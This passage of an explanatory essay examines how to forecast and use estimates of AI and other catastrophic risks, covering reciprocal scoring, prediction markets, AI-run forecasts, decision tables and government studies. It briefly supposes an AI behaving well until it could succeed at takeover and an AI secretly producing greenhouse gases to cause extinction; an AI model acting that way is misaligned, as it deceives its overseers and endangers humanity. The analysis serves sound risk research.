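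*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to give their opinion without being scored, to earn money under a proper scoring rule, or to earn money for predicting the answers of a separate team of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). People under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those who were not scored. They were slightly less accurate than people under the proper scoring rule, though not significantly so, and spent as much time and consulted as many sources as that group. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. The method suits this kind of question because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that a government did not adopt.

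The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people do research. This helps most when research brings people closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor question that assumption for AI risk, along with the assumption that forecasters have no easier way to guess what the other group will say. Forecasters now have an easier way, because the tournament published its medians. A person who privately puts the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.01%, but will be paid for matching a group of AI experts, should answer something close to that group's published 3%. If everyone reasons like this, forecasts in the next tournament may agree more closely even though nobody has learned anything.

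FRI reduced this problem by asking participants for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's, so nobody had to hide an unusual opinion to win money. But nothing rewarded them for getting their own long-run forecasts right.

Clancy reports in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave much lower estimates of extinction from any cause by 2100. Among superforecasters, the most accurate fifth on this measure put the risk at 0.4% and the least accurate fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy suggests that the people who best predict their opponents' answers probably understand the opposing arguments best, which would be a reason to give their estimates more weight.

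Another possible explanation is that people often assume others think roughly as they do. Someone who makes this assumption and puts extinction at 32% will guess far too high for both groups, whose medians were 6% and 1%, while someone at 1% will guess well without understanding any arguments. This can't easily explain why the best predictors among the experts were so far below the experts' own median, but it could account for much of the gap between that median and the worst predictors' higher estimates. Predicting opinions well may also be a social skill that has little to do with judging catastrophes.

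### Forecasts over decades

Tetlock's early research, which ran for about 20 years from the 1980s, found that experts' accuracy on political questions fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead. Later tournaments identified people who did better, but over months rather than decades. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. That lead is impressive, but it doesn't show whether superforecasters can make accurate predictions about 2100.

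Direct evidence on longer periods is scarce. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues published an analysis of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions were about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which national borders would shift, both of which change slowly and rarely. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range.

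In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander calls this study the "lone bright spot" for long-term forecasting. It is relevant to existential risk because its events were rare, and it suggests that knowledge of a subject can remain useful for decades. But few countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, so the result depends on a small number of events. The forecasters also knew of earlier cases of countries building nuclear weapons and borders changing, while nobody estimating the risk of extinction has comparable precedents.

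AI may eventually make such studies quicker. Companies that build AI forecasters already test them on past questions, giving them only information from before the event. Alexander describes a more ambitious test, in which researchers would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and then ask it to forecast decades that have already passed. They could get results for 50-year forecasts in days. The results would apply to that system rather than to people, and the researchers would have to be sure that it had no knowledge of later events.

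He also reports that FRI is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players develop civilisations, to test AI forecasts. Researchers can restart a saved game as often as they like, or change one decision and watch what follows. FRI wants to find out whether AI systems can predict the effects of a decision. The same set-up could in principle test small probabilities. If a forecaster gave a collapse a 1 in 1,000 chance, researchers could replay the game 100,000 times and check whether it happened about 100 times. However, skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to the real world.

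### Why can't markets price extinction?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. If the contract costs 10 cents, traders as a group treat the event as about 10% likely. Anyone with a better estimate can profit by trading, which moves the price toward that estimate.

Prediction markets don't work for estimating the risk of extinction. A $1 contract on human extinction can't benefit its buyer, because it pays nothing if humanity survives and nobody is there to collect the money if humanity dies out. Its price should therefore be close to zero however large the risk is.

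One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. The deal makes sense for someone who doubts that the repayment date will arrive. It amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. That rate doesn't directly give a probability of catastrophe, because the interest also has to compensate the lender for waiting and for the chance that the borrower won't pay.

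A prediction market could pay out on a catastrophe that leaves survivors, but the payout may be decades away. At an interest rate of 4%, a dollar to be paid in 50 years is worth 14 cents today. If the market pays no interest on deposits, a contract that pays a dollar after 50 years should cost about 1.4 cents for a 10% risk and about 2.1 cents for a 15% risk. Few traders would tie up their money for 50 years to correct a pricing error of less than a cent.

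Existing questions therefore tend to concern smaller disasters and nearer dates. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* includes several, among them a market that gave a 44% chance of an AI disaster costing at least a trillion dollars before 2070. Another question, about a disaster causing a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, received a higher probability than one about 100,000 deaths. This was mainly because economic damage also counted, and the wording included misuse of AI and its use in conflicts. Someone who read only the number of deaths in the title would misunderstand the forecast.

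Metaculus is a forecasting platform where people mostly compete for points and reputation. Its question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In early 2025, its 135 forecasters gave a median probability of 75% and a mean of 64%. Unlike with a forecast of extinction, people will be able to score these forecasts against the outcome within a few years.

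### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began publishing a regularly updated set of such forecasts, all made by AI systems. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the set, called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). At launch, AIRO took the median of answers from four models, two from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and two from Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5). According to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models run every week. Each one chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and gives its probabilities with a short explanation.

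A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity. FRI had asked the human experts on its forecasting panel similar questions in May and June 2026.

| Catastrophe by the end of | AI-caused: models | AI-caused: experts | Any cause: models | Any cause: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' estimated chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within a year was only 0.01%. Their medians imply a risk of about 0.29% a year between 2030 and 2050, falling to about 0.14% a year in the second half of the century. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks later Harford gave the 2050 figure as less than 5%, which may reflect one of the weekly updates.

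The case for trusting these numbers is that AI systems have become good at ordinary forecasting. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes FRI's main test, on which 39 superforecasters set the human standard. Over nine days, each answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200, first alone and then after seeing the others' reasoning. In July 2026 FRI announced that an AI system had matched the superforecasters. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

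Parity here means that the scores were statistically indistinguishable, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) makes this point and compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. Its author, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, thinks the systems are close to skilled humans but still sometimes misapply probability or trust their own reasoning too much. A test with a few hundred ordinary questions could not tell F from G, whether the forecasters were people or machines.

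AI forecasters would be well suited to a test that could measure skill at estimating rare catastrophes, since they can answer thousands of questions. But running AIRO every week doesn't create thousands of tests, because 52 weekly forecasts about the same disaster can be checked against only one outcome.

The models' answers may also repeat published estimates, as Kauk suspected of other language models, and AIRO's models can look those estimates up. Their 12.3% for 2100 is very close to the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, but well above the 5% from FRI's more recent panel. The four models come from only two companies and were probably trained on much of the same text, so taking their median may remove little of their shared error.

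FRI also asks the models to estimate the risk if AI improves faster than expected. On that assumption, their estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.7%. This figure deserves less confidence than the others. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier, and that FRI's researchers expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden fix.

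### From small disasters to large ones

AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms from AI-related incidents, including epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI, may be its most useful feature for testing. As Harford explains, the thresholds start as low as a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and people will be able to observe losses of that size. If the models overestimated such incidents tenfold, that would be reason to doubt their forecasts of larger harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of human experts has made similar forecasts, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about smaller AI disasters and losses from cybercrime.

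Extrapolating from disasters that kill a thousand people to ones that kill 800 million, a tenth of humanity, still requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, about one in 900 of the disasters that kill at least a thousand people would kill at least 800 million. With an exponent of 1, it would be one in 800,000. A perfect record of forecasting the smaller disasters would be compatible with either exponent. An AI takeover might have no smaller versions to forecast, if a system capable of one had good reason to behave well until it could succeed.

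The comparison is further complicated because AIRO counts a harm as reaching the level of 100,000 deaths if it causes equivalent illness or $220 billion in damage. A series of expensive software failures could therefore confirm a forecast at that level but provide little evidence about deadly failures.

### Near-term indicators

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or effects on employment. These are neither unique nor especially rare, so a good record on them is some evidence that a forecaster will do well on the next one. But they warn that what a forecast means depends on how the question defines its terms. When they wrote in 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer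 science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast on that definition but thought it meant little for policy.

When forecasters miss on an indicator, they can at least find out why. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for the Cybench hacking tasks was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Others were wrong about AI companies rather than AI, expecting the companies to avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. A forecaster who learns of such a mistake can correct it the following year.

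Whether indicators also test estimates of catastrophe depends on how closely the two are connected. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, one of the best near-term questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between sceptics and worried experts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, and its results show a closer link. The specialists' median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

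Researchers can give an AI system the virology test and see how it does, but checking the 1.5% estimate takes much longer. Even if the risk stayed constant, the world would have to go almost 200 years without such an epidemic before anyone could reject that figure as too high at the usual 5% level.

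## What can such estimates be used for?

A government deciding how strictly to regulate AI or virus research can't wait two centuries to find out whether a forecast was right. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. They accept such forecasting as academic research and think it may help companies and other private decision makers. But a government uses its power over people who may disagree with it, so it owes them reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can adequately justify these probabilities.

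### Reasons a sceptic could accept

A forecaster can try to justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases. Car insurers do this well, because their estimates might change by only 20% or so if they used a different set of drivers. Political events are harder because it is less clear which past cases are similar. Philip Tetlock has said that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can be used to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

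A reliable theory could replace past cases as the basis for an estimate, as physics partly does for asteroids. For AI, the main unknowns are technological progress and governance, which nobody knows how to model in the same way. Some researchers use the number of calculations the brain performs to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates much less reliable than those about asteroids. The estimates are also irrelevant to whether people would lose control of AI.

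The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and in their written explanations they mostly speculated about what an AI might do. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a track record can show whom to trust, although whether it can depends heavily on how researchers design the test.

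Someone who publishes odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because nobody has to bet. But a government that banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download would have to explain the risk estimate behind the ban, because the ban would definitely burden people who can reasonably doubt the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to understand that no validated method produced these particular numbers. A new preface, added when AI as Normal Technology reissued the essay in October 2026, made clear that they do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan himself advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI progress.

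AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* does accept such calculations for pandemics. It cites a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory disease killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Governments did not prepare adequately. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemics since 2009, and most of those recommendations were never carried out. Even a well-supported estimate may therefore have little influence on policy.

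### Does ignoring the numbers settle anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor say the risk is unknown, but they also oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk, and recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Aryeh Englander replied on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. He also asked whether governments should look for policies that would still help if the risk were high.

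A government that declines to state a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a $1 billion programme would reduce the risk of human extinction by one hundredth of its current level, and the government normally spends up to $1 million to prevent a death. With 8 billion people alive, the programme is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 80,000. If the government rejects it as too expensive, it is treating the risk as lower than that.

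Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government sometimes has to disregard information it can't justify to the public, as a court may exclude hearsay that is probably true. This is a reasonable argument against imposing heavy burdens on the basis of someone's p(doom). It is a much less persuasive argument against investigating the danger, because investigation costs little and restricts nobody.

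In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends the rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency rooms already work this way. They investigate many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

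Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that rubber seals in its booster rockets might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their figure either. Price says that people who manage risks often have to rely on contested expert estimates.

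For AI, he suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide to the highest acceptable risk, which he puts at about one serious accident per 10 million flights. But a flight lasts a few hours, whereas an extinction estimate usually covers decades. If 1 in 10 million were the limit for a year, it would be about 1 in 100,000 for a century. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone at about 4 in 100,000 by 2100. Nearly every hazard in this literature would therefore exceed that limit, so it can't help a government decide which to deal with first.

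Neil Thompson, director of MIT's FutureTech research group, made a similar comparison after the 2026 Delphi study, telling the University of Queensland (2026) that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks above 10% as intolerable. They would, but the study's "catastrophic outcomes" included financial losses of $100 billion, and engineers in those industries can check many of their estimates against accidents and equipment failures.

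Price places the burden of proof on those who want to set the danger aside, who must show that it is small enough, while Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict people's freedom, who must show that it is large enough. Both can be right, because the first principle is about whether to investigate a warning and the second is about what a government may do to people because of it. *Challenger* illustrates the difference. NASA could have avoided the disaster by waiting for warmer weather, whereas halting AI development for years would mean giving up far more, possibly including lives if it delayed new medicines.

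### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Price's rule resembles Blaise Pascal's argument that it is rational to believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in some arguments about extinction. Suppose humanity's survival would allow 10¹⁶ more people to live, and we value their lives as much as our own. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then be worth as much as saving 10,000 people today. But nobody can tell whether a policy lowers the risk by one in a trillion or raises it by that much.

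Philosophers call a related problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an absurdly large reward in return. However unlikely you think he is to pay, he can promise a reward large enough to give handing over the wallet a positive expected value.

Price replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim for AI risk are far from tiny. A 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of arithmetic. They point out that even a 1% risk of a catastrophe short of extinction would call for drastic policies, which is why they want to see a method behind the 1%. They and Price disagree here mainly about the evidence.

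The calculation also gives a moderate result for people who think the risk is much lower. At David Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million by 2070, the expected number of deaths is about 1,600. That would justify some spending on prevention, but many other dangers would deserve higher priority. The conclusion becomes extreme only when someone multiplies a very small probability by the value of a very large future population.

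One proposed solution is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off. But if the cut-off is 1 in a million and each of 1,000 laboratories carries a risk of 1 in 2 million, a regulator who assessed each laboratory separately would ignore them all, though together they carry a risk of 1 in 2,000. Another proposed solution is to limit how much value any outcome can have, which would make the deaths of 8 billion people count as less than twice as bad as the deaths of 4 billion.

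*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* concludes that urgent research and precautions are warranted if there is at least a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. This condition avoids very small numbers, and it is easier to meet than a 1% chance of extinction because the technology might well turn out to be harmless.

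### A forecast in a cost-benefit calculation

In his returns-to-science report, Clancy used subjective forecasts from the 2022 tournament to help answer a real policy question, whether a philanthropist should try to speed up science. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science could also bring forward the day when terrorists can design viruses deadlier than any in nature.

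To compare the two, he needed the risk for each year, whereas the tournament had asked for the risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100. If *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the probabilities that the event happens by two dates *n* years apart, and the annual risk between them is constant, that risk is

*r* = 1 − [(1 − *F*₂) / (1 − *F*₁)]^(1/*n*)

The table applies this formula to the median forecasts for a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity. Each annual figure covers the period since the date in the row above, or since 2022 in the first row.

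| By the end of | Superforecasters | Annual risk | Experts | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25% | 0.03% | 1.22% | 0.15% |
| 2050 | 1.5% | 0.06% | 8% | 0.35% |
| 2100 | 4% | 0.05% | 10.25% | 0.05% |

Both groups' forecasts imply that the annual risk rises after 2030. The experts' forecasts imply a much higher risk than the superforecasters' until 2050 and about the same risk after that, which would be easy to miss in the original figures.

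Clancy calculated that, if there is no risk to civilisation itself, the benefits of science outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15% of the population in an average year, or 12 million people today. Even at the experts' highest annual risk, an average pandemic of this kind would have to kill more than 40% of humanity to reach that limit. He put the experts' estimate of extra deaths at about 20 times the superforecasters', but both were well below the limit. A policymaker can therefore support faster science on these grounds without deciding which group is right.

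This changes when Clancy includes the possibility that a new technology ends civilisation. The experts' estimate of the annual extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, someone who accepts the experts' figure and thinks the future is worth more than 100 years of humanity's present welfare should not want to accelerate science. With the superforecasters' figure, that threshold would rise to about 14,000 years if nothing else in the calculation changed.

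Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but a reader who prefers the experts can reach the opposite conclusion with the same calculation. The subjective forecasts did not settle whether to speed up science, but they showed that the answer depends on the risk of extinction and the value of the long-run future, and hardly at all on pandemics that civilisation would survive.

### Alternatives to a single number

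The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates likelihood and confidence separately. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The panel rates confidence from very low to very high, according to the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. On these scales, an impact by a 10-kilometre asteroid this century is exceptionally unlikely, with very high confidence. Someone might call extinction from AI very unlikely, but with very low confidence. The panel normally uses the likelihood terms only when its confidence is high, so it might decline to give extinction from AI a likelihood at all.

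These scales would need changes before anyone could use them for extinction. Risks of 0.9% and one in a billion are both "exceptionally unlikely", though they warrant very different policies.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers called Belief and Plausibility. Suppose you have seen three of a die's six faces, and one has a star while the other two are blank. At least one face in six has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen faces could also have stars, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

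Lohn would ask an expert on AI to divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. One person might answer 25%, 75% and 0%, and another 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. If asked for a single probability, both could say 25%, since each is three times as certain of safety as of catastrophe. But the first thinks the evidence is complete, while the second thinks there is hardly any.

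Asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe, and how strong it is against one, gives a policymaker useful information but doesn't settle what to do. For the second expert, Belief in a catastrophe is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. A government would ignore almost every unprecedented danger if it acted on Belief, and would overreact to any danger that nobody could rule out if it acted on Plausibility.

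Another option is an imprecise probability, which is a range of values, such as 0.01% to 10%, with no claim that some are more likely than others. One policy is then clearly better than another if it gives a better expected result at every value in the range. Often neither policy is better at every value, so the decision maker needs a further rule. Kutej and Rass list imprecise probability among several frameworks for cases with little data or deep uncertainty. Another is robust decision making, which looks for policies that do reasonably well under many different assumptions.

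### One decision at three levels of risk

Suppose a new technology might cause a disaster that kills 800 million people by 2100. If preventing a death is worth $1 million, the loss would be $800 trillion. A government can do nothing, spend $20 billion on monitoring and safety research that would cut the risk by a tenth, or restrict the technology, which would halve the risk but cost $20 trillion in lost benefits. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores interest. The table gives the expected benefit of each policy minus its cost.

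| Risk of disaster | Do nothing | Monitor and research | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | **0** | −$12 billion | −$20 trillion |
| 1% | 0 | **+$780 billion** | −$16 trillion |
| 10% | 0 | +$8 trillion | **+$20 trillion** |

Monitoring becomes worthwhile at a risk of 0.025%, and restriction becomes better than monitoring at about 6.2%. Two advisers who put the risk at 0.1% and 5% differ by a factor of 50, yet both should recommend monitoring. In the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and AI experts put it at 12%. These forecasts differ by only a factor of about six, but they support different policies because they fall on opposite sides of the 6.2% threshold.

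If the government can't choose between the three risk levels, it could compare the policies by their greatest possible regret, which is how much worse each could turn out than the best policy. Doing nothing would be $20 trillion worse if the risk were 10%, and restriction would be about $20 trillion worse if the risk were 0.01%. Monitoring would be at most $12 trillion worse, so it is the robust choice. But if the government also considers a risk of 20%, the greatest possible regret from monitoring rises to $44 trillion, and restriction becomes the robust choice. A robust method therefore still requires someone to judge which estimates are worth considering.

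The assumed effects of the policies matter as much as the probability of disaster. If restriction cut the risk by only a quarter, it would beat monitoring only if the risk were above about 17%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restriction would increase the risk, no estimate, however high, would justify restriction on these grounds.

Malcolm Sharpe, another reader who commented on AI Snake Oil, thinks this makes p(doom) useless for policy. People can describe what would happen if nobody deflected asteroids or tried to cut emissions. But AI companies make their systems more controllable to sell them, so it is unclear what AI without safety work would look like. This is a real problem, though an analyst can reduce it by asking for two probabilities, one with the policy and one without, as the Delphi study did.

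Forecasts conditional on future events can also help. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Their median was 2% if AI has progressed slowly by 2030 and 10% if it has progressed rapidly. In the example above, the government could start with monitoring and agree in advance to consider restrictions if progress turned out to be rapid, since the speed of progress is much easier to observe than the risk. It should not assume that slowing AI down would lower the risk from 10% to 2%, because a slowdown in one country might only let less careful developers take the lead.

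### What official bodies have done

The US Congress has twice asked for expert studies of such risks, and neither produced an overall probability of catastrophe. A 2020 defence law led to one of them, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). Its committee examined the methods but did not carry out a risk analysis itself. It identified seven classes of scenario that could lead to nuclear war, including accidental and unauthorised launches, and warned that analysts who leave any out will underestimate the risk.

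The committee found that experts' opinions are often the only information available, and called the policy relevance of an overall risk figure "unclear". It was more positive about narrower questions, such as how likely a border detector is to pick up a given level of radiation, which nuclear sites most need inspecting, or how much different investments would reduce a risk. Analysts can answer some of these with test data, and a comparison between two investments may be sound even if nobody knows the total risk. The second phase of the study, on the assumptions behind US nuclear strategy, led to a restricted report, and the National Academies published an abbreviated version in 2023.

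The other study began with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction (Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). A permanent collapse with survivors would count only as a global catastrophe, so an official estimate under the Act would leave out such collapses, which Ord's 1 in 6 estimate includes.

The Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency gave the work to the RAND Corporation. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, cover six hazards (this is Anu Narayanan, not Arvind). One section has the title "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". They describe the likelihood of each hazard and, in a separate column, the quality of the evidence:

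| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and observations of asteroids |
| Super-eruption | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that they occur, but incomplete records |
| Warming above 4°C | Less than 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war this century | Published estimates from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
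| Severe pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural pandemics, little for engineered ones |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

They also expect the risks from asteroids and volcanoes to stay the same or fall over the next decade and the other risks to rise, though they can't say with any confidence how much the risk from AI will rise.

Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans for hazards with adequate evidence. For the rest, they recommend research and strategies that can adapt to uncertainty that may never go away. This is sensible, but a government that waits for adequate evidence about an unprecedented hazard could wait until it is too late. For AI, their options range from monitoring released systems to pausing development until safety protocols exist. For response and recovery, they list food stockpiles for nuclear war and evacuations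 for asteroids, but suggest nothing for AI because the possible outcomes are too uncertain.

In 2025, RAND researchers looked for reasons to rule out particular ways AI might cause human extinction. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, they ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but thought an AI could plausibly cause extinction by secretly producing enormous quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The article objects that an AI able to take over that much industry without detection could presumably also make more warheads.

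Readers can raise such an objection only when an estimate sets out each route to disaster, rather than giving just a figure such as 5%. The journal also objects to using extinction as the standard, because a nuclear war that AI helped to start might kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction, and a government that planned only for extinction would have no reason to prepare for it.
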